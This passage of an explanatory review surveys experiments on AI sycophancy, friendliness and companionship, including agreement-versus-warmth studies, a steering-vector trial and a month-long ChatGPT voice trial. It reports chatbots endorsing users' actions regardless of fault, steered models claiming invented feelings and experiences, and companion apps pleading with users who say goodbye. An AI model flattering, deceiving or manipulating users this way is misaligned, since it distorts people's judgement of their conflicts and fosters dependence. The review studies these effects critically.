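People who had received disagreement were also more likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages to the other person (75%, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement). Nobody sent these messages, so they are evidence about intentions rather than behaviour.

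The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show how much of each gap came from agreement making people surer of themselves and how much from disagreement making them less sure. The team found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. People predictably feel more in the right after being told they are, so the result matters mainly because ordinary chatbots behave like the agreeing version. When the researchers gave the conversations from study 3 to the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5, both models endorsed users' actions at rates close to the agreeing chatbot's.

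Harm is also harder to show in study 3 than in the other two. For the imagined dilemmas, the forum's verdict provides a rough standard for who was at fault. For the live chats, the team chose kinds of conflict where reasonable arguments could support either side, and each chatbot took its assigned position whatever the user told it. Some of these users were presumably in the right, and for them the disagreeing chatbot gave worse advice.

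The agreeing chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the disagreeing one. This is another fault, even when the user is in the right, because considering why the other person is upset may still help the user handle the quarrel better.

### Crossing agreement with warmth

In study 2a, the team tested whether a friendly tone contributes to these effects by preparing four replies to each dilemma. The first was GPT-4o's original answer, which sided with the poster in the model's usual style. For the second, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite this answer to disagree with the poster, using the human commenter's arguments but keeping the style. For the other two, they had it rewrite both replies in the more intimate, casual tone of a close friend, with the same content. These are the openings of the four replies about the pregnancy.

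| | Machine-like | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | "You are in the wrong." | "Hey there, I think it's important to be honest with you" |
| Agrees | "You're not in the wrong." | "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong." |

Each participant read one of the four versions. The next table shows how right people felt they were, relative to the average for those who read the machine-like disagreeing reply. The figures are derived from the regression results in the preprint.

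| | Machine-like | Warm | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Agrees | +2.07 | +2.15 | +0.08 |
| Effect of agreement | +2.07 | +2.00 | |

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the versions of the other. Agreement raised the rating by 2.07 points in the machine-like replies and 2.00 in the warm ones, so its main effect is about 2.04. The main effect of warmth is the average of 0.15 and 0.08, or about 0.12.

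Warmth raised scores by 0.08 when the reply agreed and by 0.15 when it disagreed. The difference between these effects, called the interaction, was −0.07, so warmth had a similarly small effect in both cases. If people who read the warm, agreeing reply had scored +3.15 instead of +2.15, the interaction would have been +0.93, and warmth would have made agreement much more persuasive.

Neither warmth nor its interaction with agreement had a statistically significant effect on how much people felt they were in the right, so chance could easily have produced differences of this size. The same was true of willingness to repair the relationship, which was 0.12 points higher with warm replies when the reply disagreed and 0.09 points lower when it agreed.

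### Why this doesn't prove that tone has no effect

A result that isn't significant may mean there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, helps tell these apart. In the disagreeing replies, the interval for warmth's effect on feeling in the right runs from −0.16 to 0.47 points, and the interval for the interaction from −0.51 to 0.38.

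The experiment rules out an effect of warmth anywhere near as large as the two-point effect of agreement. It doesn't rule out an effect of 0.4 points, which would be more than a third of agreement's effect in the live chats. To show that warmth makes no practical difference, researchers would choose the smallest effect that matters in advance, then check that the whole interval is smaller than that in either direction. With a threshold of a quarter of a point, this result would fail the test.

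In a design like this one, researchers need about four times as many people to measure an interaction as precisely as a main effect. With 804 people, the team could measure the large effect of agreement well but could easily have missed a modest tendency for warmth to make flattery more convincing.

The warm and machine-like replies also differed less in tone than their labels suggest, at least for the pregnancy dilemma. The machine-like agreeing reply was already kind. It called the poster's wish to share the news understandable, described him as thoughtful and told him not to feel guilty. The warm version added "Hey there" and a chattier manner. A flat machine-like reply, such as "You did nothing wrong", would have made a stronger contrast.

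Changing the tone of the disagreeing replies also changed some of their content. The machine-like version suggested that such insensitivity might be why the sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. The warm version left this out and added that the poster probably hadn't meant to upset anyone and would handle things better next time. Even so, the experiment didn't detect that the gentler criticism made people feel less at fault.

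Cheng and colleagues conclude that changes of style are unlikely to remedy sycophancy. That seems right, since even an effect at the edge of the confidence interval wouldn't cancel a two-point shift. The Decoder went further, reporting that a neutral tone made no difference at all, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Each person also read only one short message, and warmth might matter more after weeks of conversation, when a user has become attached to the chatbot.

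### People preferred the agreeing replies

In all three experiments, people rated the quality of the agreeing replies about 9% to 15% higher. In studies 2a and 3, they also trusted the agreeing version 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

People who received agreement didn't seem to notice that the AI was one-sided. In their written reflections, 7% of them described it as objective or unbiased without being asked, compared with 8% of those who received disagreement. In study 2b, agreement affected people more when they considered the adviser objective. But the study didn't randomly assign this impression, so people who already agreed with the reply may have been more inclined to call it objective.

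Study 2b also tested whether people discount flattery when they know a machine wrote it. Everyone read machine-like replies generated by AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. People trusted the supposedly human replies more and rated them higher, but agreement swayed both groups by similar amounts. Labeling replies as AI-written therefore probably wouldn't protect users much.

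These preferences give developers a bad incentive. Developers can use approval ratings as a reward in training, as happened before ChatGPT's April 2025 update, and they want people to come back. A developer that makes its chatbot more willing to disagree may see its ratings and usage fall, while the benefit goes to users' friends and relatives, who don't rate the replies. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will solve the problem and propose that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

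Tone may matter more for this incentive than for people's judgement. The next table shows the effect of agreement in study 2a for each style, based on the preprint's regression results.

| Outcome | Effect of agreement, machine-like replies | Effect of agreement, warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +0.83 | +0.26 |
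| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | −0.02 |

When the replies were machine-like, people clearly preferred agreement. This preference was much weaker when the replies were warm, and people then had about as much moral trust in the AI whether it agreed or disagreed. Tone barely changed the effect of agreement on how people judged the conflict. A chatbot that disagrees in a friendly way might therefore win much of the approval that a flattering one gets and still lead people to reconsider.

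The pattern is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. In the Science version, only the interaction for moral trust remains significant after the team's correction for testing several outcomes at once, and its confidence interval barely excludes zero. The journal article gives this interaction as −0.57, but the preprint gives −0.63 for moral trust and −0.57 for willingness to use the AI again, so one of them probably contains a copying error. A larger experiment could test directly whether warm disagreement weakens the preference for flattery.

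### Where an ordinary chatbot falls

Hall and Hart (2026) included a group that talked to an ordinary chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments lacked. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"). Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

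People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. The default chatbot had similar effects to the validating one.

This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that standard models endorse users about as often as a chatbot instructed to agree, and it adds direct evidence that people also respond to the two in similar ways. But as with warmth in study 2a, failing to find a difference between two groups doesn't show that they are equal.

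Longer messages also don't necessarily show more thought. Someone whose chatbot keeps disagreeing has to defend themselves, and might write three paragraphs without reconsidering anything. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't. As Lee points out, Hall and Hart didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision, and they covered only one conversation on one kind of problem. They also compared three chatbots without varying the tone within each, so they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of any coldness that came with it.

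Some people make major decisions on a chatbot's advice. Lee cites a South Korean government survey, published in October 2026, of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group (about 80 people) said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show how many of them had already made up their minds before the chatbot agreed with them.

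### The debate over the human comparison

In July 2026, Science published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study, with a reply from Cheng and colleagues. Meng accepted that the experiments established a causal link between agreeable AI and people's intentions.

Meng's main doubt was about the human baseline. In a passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they flatter each other too. A friend who hears about the pregnancy announcement may well be gentler than a stranger on Reddit.

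Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. Users treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion, so no single baseline is ideal. The team used people with no stake in the conflict as its baseline because users often see AI as neutral. It got similar results when paid online workers judged the forum posts instead. They agree that we don't yet know whether close friends would have been more lenient.

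Meng's objection weakens the claim about how much more sycophantic AI is than people. If friends endorsed the actions in the advice requests 70% of the time, the gap between the models and people would shrink from 48 points to 17. The objection matters much less for the experiments, which compared two kinds of AI reply. A friend's flattery could distort somebody's judgement in the same way.

Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic and less useful, which would discourage people from using them. Participants in study 2a had a weaker preference for agreement when replies were warm, which gives some reason to think that developers could avoid part of this problem by keeping replies warm.

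In their reply, quoted by Simanaitis, Cheng and colleagues agree that researchers need to separate the roles of emotional validation and perceived authority. They point to study 2a, which separated sycophancy from a warm, friendly style, and conclude that the style "does not account for the observed effects". The data support this, since agreement had a large effect even in the machine-like replies.

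However, a reply can validate someone's feelings without having a friendly style. The machine-like reply that took the poster's side also told him that his wish to share the news was natural and that he shouldn't feel guilty. Study 2a therefore can't separate the effect of approving what he did from the effect of comforting him about how he felt. Testing that would require one reply that comforts him but tells him he was wrong, and another that approves of what he did without comforting him.

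## A month with friendlier and colder versions of one model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with AISI that tested friendliness over a month of conversations, rather than with a single short message as in Cheng and colleagues' test of warmth. The researchers made five versions of one model, from aloof to very friendly, and had 2,026 UK adults each talk to one of them every weekday. People liked the friendlier versions more, although this preference shrank over the month, and users of those versions were sadder when the conversations ended. The researchers found no clear difference in mental health or loneliness between users of the friendlier and colder versions.

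The versions differed in relationship-seeking, meaning friend-like behaviour such as humour, simulated feeling, stories the model tells about itself and signs of personal interest in the user.

### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, its activations, and the next layer transforms them. Some traits of a model's replies roughly correspond to a direction in these numbers. If researchers add a small amount in the direction for friendliness, the replies become friendlier. If they subtract it, the replies become colder. The list of numbers they add is called a steering vector:

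h′ = h + λv

Here *h* stands for the original activations at one layer, *v* for the steering vector and *λ* for its strength. Suppose a tiny model has only three activations, h = (2, −1, 4), and the vector is v = (0.4, 0.6, −0.2). With λ = 1, the activations become (2.4, −0.4, 3.8). With λ = −0.5, they become (1.8, −1.3, 4.1). The rest of the model then runs as usual on the altered activations.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues had three language models write thousands of conversations in which each message had one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They then adjusted *v* to minimise this quantity over 15,896 examples:

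loss = −log σ(dβ × [log(P_steered(friendly) / P_original(friendly)) − log(P_steered(aloof) / P_original(aloof))])

The function σ is the same one that Arena uses to turn differences in strength into chances of winning. For each example, *d* is randomly 1 or −1, and the steered model has *dv* added to its activations. When *d* is 1, the loss falls if steering makes the friendly reply more likely and the aloof one less likely, and when *d* is −1, it falls if steering does the opposite. This trains a single vector that makes the model friendlier when added and colder when subtracted. The constant *β*, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model departs from the original. The model's own weights stay fixed during training.

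The team tried vectors at several layers of two Llama models and chose layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, where steering changed friendliness strongly without making the text much less coherent. For the trials they used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. These invented replies to a user whose job interview went badly illustrate the range.

| λ | Reply |
|---|---|
| −1 | "Interview outcomes depend on many factors. You can request feedback from the employer." |
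| 0 | "I'm sorry it didn't go well. Would you like to go over the questions you found hard?" |
| 1 | "Oh no, I've been thinking about you all day! I still remember how awful I felt after my own worst interview." |

The last reply differs from the first in tone and also contains two false statements, since a chatbot hasn't been thinking about anyone all day and has never had a job interview. Kirk and colleagues count such claims of lived experience as part of relationship-seeking.

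Steering also changed how much the model agreed with users. On a set of benchmarks, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than the trials used. This fits the Oxford finding that warmer models agree more often with users' false beliefs. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics stayed fairly stable between λ = −1 and λ = 1. Participants therefore got a friendly manner, invented experiences and probably extra agreement together, and the results can't show which of these affected them.

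### Why the team didn't use a prompt

The simplest way to make a model friendlier is to ask it to be. But a researcher who asks for "slightly friendly", "friendly" and "very friendly" responses can't be sure that the steps between them are equal, or that the model will respond to them differently at all. With a steering vector, the researcher can set the strength to any number.

Kirk and colleagues compared the two methods on 245 test items, using another model to score relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Each unit of λ raised the steered Llama model's score by 2.39 points. An equivalent step in the wording of a prompt raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78. Steering lowered coherence by about 0.2 points compared with prompting. In a separate check, 297 people rated the steered replies for relationship-seeking, and their ratings rose linearly with λ.

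Steering is also harder for users to undo than prompting. A participant who finds the chatbot gushing might tell it to act more like a tool, and if it does, that person no longer receives the treatment the researchers assigned. In simulated conversations, such requests lowered the scores of prompted models by 3.9 to 4.5 points, which nearly erased the prompt's effect. The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points. But this check used λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than any version in the trials. Participants may have found a setting of 0.5 easier to override.

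The ordinary, unsteered model was as easy to redirect as the prompted ones, so the main comparisons leave it out and compare the average of the two friendlier versions with the average of the two colder ones. A 6-point difference could therefore mean that friendliness added 6 points, that coldness removed 6, or anything in between.

### Two trials with different amounts of exposure

The 2,026 people in the main trial were representative of the UK population on census measures. They talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished the trial. The researchers randomly assigned half the conversations to emotional and personal topics and half to debates about UK policy. They also randomised whether the model could see a person's earlier chats. The five versions, two kinds of topic and two memory settings made 20 combinations, with about 100 people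 in each.

A second trial gave 1,506 people from the same pool a single session and surveyed them a month later. Comparing the two trials helps show which effects need repeated contact, but people weren't randomly assigned between them, so this comparison is weaker evidence than comparisons within either trial.

The next table gives the average differences between the friendlier and colder versions in the main trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

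| Outcome | Friendlier minus colder versions (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +5.4 |
| Likeable | +7.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Wanting to discuss problems with it, using its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
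| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

Every difference except the one for helpfulness is statistically significant. Most of them are modest for a scale of 100 points.

### The early lead in engagingness

After the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of the friendlier versions fell by 0.17 points per session, which accounts for about half of the change. The rest came from the colder versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

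Participants never found the friendlier versions more helpful. The average difference was 0.22 points, with a confidence interval from −1.85 to 2.29, and it stayed about the same all month. Emotional topics were similarly appealing at first. People found emotional conversations 2.7 points more engaging than political ones in the first session, but the difference disappeared over time. They also found emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful on average.

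Developers usually collect preferences for training from single conversations. A developer who measured engagingness on the first day would have overestimated the friendlier versions' advantage on the twentieth day by a factor of nearly three. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal had a similar weakness.

Memory made little difference to how much people liked the model, although 84% of those whose model could see earlier chats thought it was personalised, compared with 33% of the others. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day Google DeepMind trial with 992 participants, similarly found that repeated use changed people's sense of an AI's competence, usefulness and closeness more than personalisation did. Participants in that trial discussed only relationships, and personalisation did affect some other results, such as how people shared information.

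### Sadness at the end, and the choice to say goodbye

Once a week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. These ratings were 6 points higher with the friendlier versions. They also rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and by a further 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ.

The increase came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model. It may therefore reflect that coming loss more than a steadily growing attachment. Someone who knows they can chat again on Monday may not be sad to stop on a Friday in week two, but may be sad in week four, when the chats are ending for good.

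People's sense of being understood by the AI fell over the month, by 1.7 points a week overall and slightly faster with the friendlier versions, which still scored much higher than the colder ones. Friendships between people also lose their novelty, but the researchers point out that in healthy friendships the sense of being understood grows.

Self-reports can be unreliable, so the team added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and chose between saying goodbye to their AI and finishing immediately. Their pay was fixed, so they earned nothing extra for the time a goodbye took. In the main trial, 43.9% chose to say goodbye, compared with 28.0% in the single-session trial.

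In the main trial, the share of people who said goodbye rose by 16 percentage points, a relative increase of a little over half. Kirk and colleagues describe people as twice as likely to say goodbye, but only the odds doubled.

The goodbye task is weaker evidence about the effect of friendliness than about the effect of exposure. Goodbyes were most common with moderately friendly versions, but they were also fairly common with the coldest version, so the friendlier and colder groups didn't differ clearly on average. The researchers suspect that some people were curious about how such a formal system would respond. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A goodbye can reflect politeness or curiosity as well as attachment, though people who chose to say goodbye reported much more sadness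 than those who didn't (65.6 points, compared with 35.9).

### Why the friendliest version wasn't the most popular

Liking and attachment didn't keep rising with λ. They peaked at about 0.5 and were lower at 1. The team described this with a cubic curve:

Y = a + bλ + cλ² + eλ³

The coefficient *b* was positive, and for most outcomes *c* and *e* were negative. In an invented example with a = 50, b = 8, c = −5 and e = −3, the curve gives these ratings.

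| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 40.0 | 45.1 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 50.0 |

When λ is near zero, the positive *b* dominates and more friendliness raises the rating. As λ grows, the squared and cubed terms matter more and eventually cancel the gain, so the friendliest version is no more popular than the ordinary one. The friendlier versions still beat the colder ones by 8.6 points on average, so comparing only the averages would miss the peak.

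The measured curves peak at 0.5 partly because the team tested only five strengths. The best strength could actually be 0.3 or 0.7, and it could differ for another model.

Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at λ = 1 to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human. A simpler possibility is that people stop believing the chatbot when it talks about its own bad interview. The ratings of 297 people in the earlier check make it unlikely that the friendliest version was harder to understand. Sycophancy is also less convincing as a full explanation for attachment, because the model's sycophancy kept rising with λ after attachment had peaked.

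People reject excessive friendliness, but the level they liked most was also about the level that produced the most attachment and the greatest wish for future AI companionship. Training on user preferences would tend to push a model towards that level and keep it there.

### Seeing AI as a friend, and as conscious

The trial's largest difference was in how people saw their relationship with the AI. The friendlier versions moved people 14.5 points towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, though the average person still placed the AI nearer to "tool". People's views had formed by the end of the first week and then stayed stable.

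People who had talked to the friendlier versions were also 11 points more likely to think that AI systems in general seem conscious. On a separate set of questions about whether AI really is conscious, has feelings or experiences pain, the difference was 4.9 points. Most participants still thought it wasn't conscious. In the single-session trial, the difference a month later was 0.6 points and could easily have been chance.

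These changes may have more to do with the content of the model's responses than with their tone. If a chatbot's responses describe its own feelings every weekday for a month, the user repeatedly reads that it has feelings. Researchers could test this by comparing two equally warm models, only one of which produces claims about an inner life.

### A better mood but no better health

The friendlier versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.9 points more than the colder ones did. This benefit also shrank over the month.

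To look for lasting effects, the researchers gave participants validated questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the four weeks. They combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score, and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

| Comparison | Emotional health | Social health |
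|---|---|---|
| Friendlier minus colder versions | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.10 to 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.13 |

This result is precise enough to rule out most effects that would matter for an average person, unlike the result for warmth in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The worst average effect on emotional health within the interval is a fall of 0.10 standard deviations, which would move somebody from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. But the researchers didn't design the trial to detect whether a small number of people fared much worse.

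The topic of conversation had a slightly clearer effect. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. At first sight, confiding in a chatbot seems mildly harmful.

The single-session trial suggests a different explanation. People who discussed politics for a month had emotional health 0.16 standard deviations better than people who had only one session, while those who discussed their feelings for a month were about the same as the single-session group. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe emotional conversations as an opportunity cost, meaning that people missed a benefit they could have had from talking about something else.

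That interpretation is plausible but shaky. It relies on comparing two groups that weren't randomly assigned, and it isn't obvious why a month of debating UK policy would make anyone less anxious. Perhaps people enjoy a short daily conversation about something other than their own problems. If the apparent benefit only reflects a difference between the groups, the emotional conversations may have done slight harm.

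*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a related AISI trial that also found no lasting benefit from discussing personal problems. In the trial, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, or about hobbies if they were in the control group. Two to three weeks later, wellbeing was no better in the group that had received advice than in the control group. A single session is a weak test, but in both trials personal conversations were no better for people than conversations about something else.

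Other studies have found benefits. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness, and a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion did better than those who didn't. The results may differ because Kirk and colleagues compared one chatbot with another, so any benefit common to both would cancel out. Their comparison with the single-session group could have revealed such a benefit, but showed none for emotional conversations. A companion built to support wellbeing may also do more good than a general model with a friendlier manner.

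### Do people want the chatbot more as they like it less?

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their 1993 theory of addiction. They propose that the brain has separate systems for "liking" a reward, the pleasure of having it, and "wanting" it, the pull towards it. In some vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive without increasing pleasure, so they may crave a drug intensely while barely enjoying it.

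Liking and wanting normally rise and fall together, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* explains, so it can be a warning sign when they diverge. The AISI trial measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the AI, and wanting mainly by separation distress. Over the month, liking for the friendlier versions fell while separation distress rose.

The trial recorded what people said they intended to do, and didn't track whether they went on to use AI companions. Anna Gausen, who works at AISI, went slightly beyond its findings when she said in her talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that people "sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less".

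Individual results are also more mixed than the averages suggest. The team estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

Across all versions, liking rose for 57.5% of people. For 23.4%, liking fell and wanting rose, which is the pattern that worries the researchers. That figure is hard to interpret because the classification uses only the direction of each change, not its size. Someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point would count the same as someone who had come to dread losing a chatbot they no longer enjoyed. The general rise in sadness in the final week would also have put more people in the "wanting rose" group.

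The comparison between versions is more informative, since the final week affected everyone. The friendlier versions increased the share of people with the worrying pattern. Kirk and colleagues express this as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

One more person in every 20 had the pattern with the friendlier versions than with the colder ones, a difference of 5 percentage points. Among people who had both a friendlier version and emotional topics, it was one more in every 12 than among people who had a colder version and political topics. These figures are called the "number needed to harm", but "harm" is misleading here because nobody showed that people with this pattern were worse off.

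A deeper problem with the measure of wanting is that a weekly rating of sadness measures a conscious feeling about a loss. Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks because they don't mean ordinary desire. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes a passage explaining that wanting in their sense need not involve a conscious goal. It is an urge that cues such as the sight of a cigarette packet can trigger. People can be sad to leave a job or finish a television series without craving either.

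The data do support the more limited conclusion that a friendly manner lost some of its appeal within a month, but people still minded losing the chatbot and wanted more AI companionship than they would have after talking to a colder one. This could be early dependence or ordinary fondness for something familiar. A stronger test would be to give people free access to the same versions after the payments stopped and record how often they came back as their enjoyment declined.

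Some people who choose to use companion apps show signs of something closer to craving. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a Reddit community for Character.AI users, where an outage led to more than 30 times the usual number of posts per hour. Many posts during outages described anxiety, restlessness or disrupted sleep. The posts came from users upset enough to write them, so they can't show how common such reactions are.

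### Friendliness in 100 models

Kirk and colleagues also checked whether commercial models were becoming more relationship-seeking. They gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score every reply on a 10-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20).

The researchers then scored the steered versions of Llama on the same prompts to express the results in terms of λ. The median model released in 2025 matched a λ of 0.27, which is between the ordinary Llama model and the moderately friendly version that people in the trial liked most and became most attached to.

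The trend is fairly convincing as a description of how models answered these prompts, but it probably isn't a good measure of what users experienced. Each model gave one reply per prompt through a developer interface, without the system prompts and saved memories of consumer apps. The prompts were designed to test for relationship-seeking, so ordinary requests might produce less of it. A model that scores the same as Llama did at a given setting also wouldn't necessarily have the same effect on people over a month, because two models can get the same score in different ways, one by joking and another by claiming to have missed the user.

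The data also end in 2025. Developers have since changed their approach to tone, so the trend may not hold for the models of late 2026. Anthropic's instruction not to ask departing users to stay is one example of this change.

### Short, paid conversations and real companionship

Researchers paid the people in the trial to talk to an assigned chatbot every day for four weeks. The conversations took each person between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes in total. Someone attached to a companion app could spend that long on it in one evening. They would also have chosen the character themselves and could talk to it late at night, when friends are asleep.

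These differences could make the trial underestimate the effects of friendliness on heavy users. The trial could also overestimate those effects, because people who dislike an overly friendly chatbot would normally stop using it, while the participants had a reason to continue. Another limitation is that the model, Llama-3.1-70B, was already much weaker than the leading systems at the time, and a more capable model might be better at seeming to understand people.

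It's also unclear who is most at risk. People who already used AI heavily reported 11.4 points more separation distress than people who rarely or never used it, and 19.9 points more desire for future AI companionship. Lonelier people found the chatbot less engaging but wanted more companionship from AI afterwards. However, none of 104 tests showed a reliable difference between groups in how strongly they responded to the combination of friendliness and emotional topics. Heavy users and lonelier people seem to respond more to chatbots of any kind. Differences between groups in their response to the combination are hard to detect, though, so the trial may have missed a moderate one.

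The trial found no health benefit from the friendly versions, but this doesn't show that they did harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that any harm would more likely come from displacement, where time with a chatbot replaces time with people, sleep or exercise. A few minutes of use a day would displace very little, so their trial is a poor test of this idea.

Some longer-term evidence does point towards displacement. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and that less interaction with other people partly explained the link. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* describes a 12-month survey of 2,149 adults in four countries that raises a similar concern. But surveys can't easily separate the effect of the chatbot from whatever led people to it. The end of a marriage, for example,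 may lead someone to start talking to a chatbot, see less of their friends and feel worse.

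## Voice, pacing and goodbyes in ChatGPT and companion apps

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a month-long trial of ChatGPT that compared text with an expressive voice and a formal one. It found only small differences between the three. People who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, but the trial can't show that the extra time was the cause.

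The evidence is clearer on how conversations end. Several companion apps often respond to a goodbye with a plea or a teaser, and experiments show that this keeps people chatting longer.

### Text, a formal voice and a lively one

The researchers asked the 981 people in the final sample, all from the United States, to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned each person a type of conversation: personal (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal (such as how historical events shaped technology) or any topic they liked. This made nine groups.

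The text groups used ordinary ChatGPT. For the voice groups, the team added a short system prompt to ChatGPT's voice mode. The engaging prompt told the model to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express its feelings and to reflect the user's emotions. The neutral prompt told it to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and to keep the same tone whatever the user felt. The two voice versions were otherwise the same, so comparing them isolates the effect of the style instruction fairly well. A difference between either version and text could come from the voice, the prompt or both, because the text groups had neither.

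The prompts changed content as well as tone. An automated classifier labelled 43% of the engaging voice's messages as empathetic, compared with 29% of the neutral voice's. People also made more small talk with the engaging voice and asked the neutral one for more advice.

Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as feeling unable to bear losing it) and problematic use (such as losing sleep or failing to cut down). The next table shows differences in points at the end of the month, adjusted for each person's earlier score.

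| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs open topics | Each standard deviation of extra daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0 to 5) | no clear difference | +0.03, possibly chance | no clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

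All of these effects are tiny. The two voices differed by at most 0.04 points on the outcomes where both had a clear effect, even though one prompt asked for captivating conversation and the other for professional distance. Most people's dependence also had little room to fall, since the average score was 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

### What the researchers assigned and what people chose

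The first three columns of numbers compare randomly assigned groups, but the last column compares people who chose how long to talk. As with the surveys in the previous section, loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, and the questionnaire taken at the start can't fully correct for that.

Daily use also complicates the randomised comparisons. Fang and colleagues adjusted for it, but the version people received affected how long they talked. People talked for 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. If a lively voice keeps people talking and the extra talking makes them lonelier, adjusting for time removes that harm from the results. The favourable results for voice therefore apply only when comparing people who talk for the same amount of time.

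The trial could have missed early effects too. Dependence and problematic use were first measured at the end of the first week, so any dependence that formed in the first few days became part of the baseline. Fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final sample. If people dropped out of different groups for different reasons, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

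Among people who talked for longer, those using the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those using text. This difference depends partly on who chose to talk to that voice for longer, so it isn't good evidence that its formality harms heavy users.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the study had no group without a chatbot.

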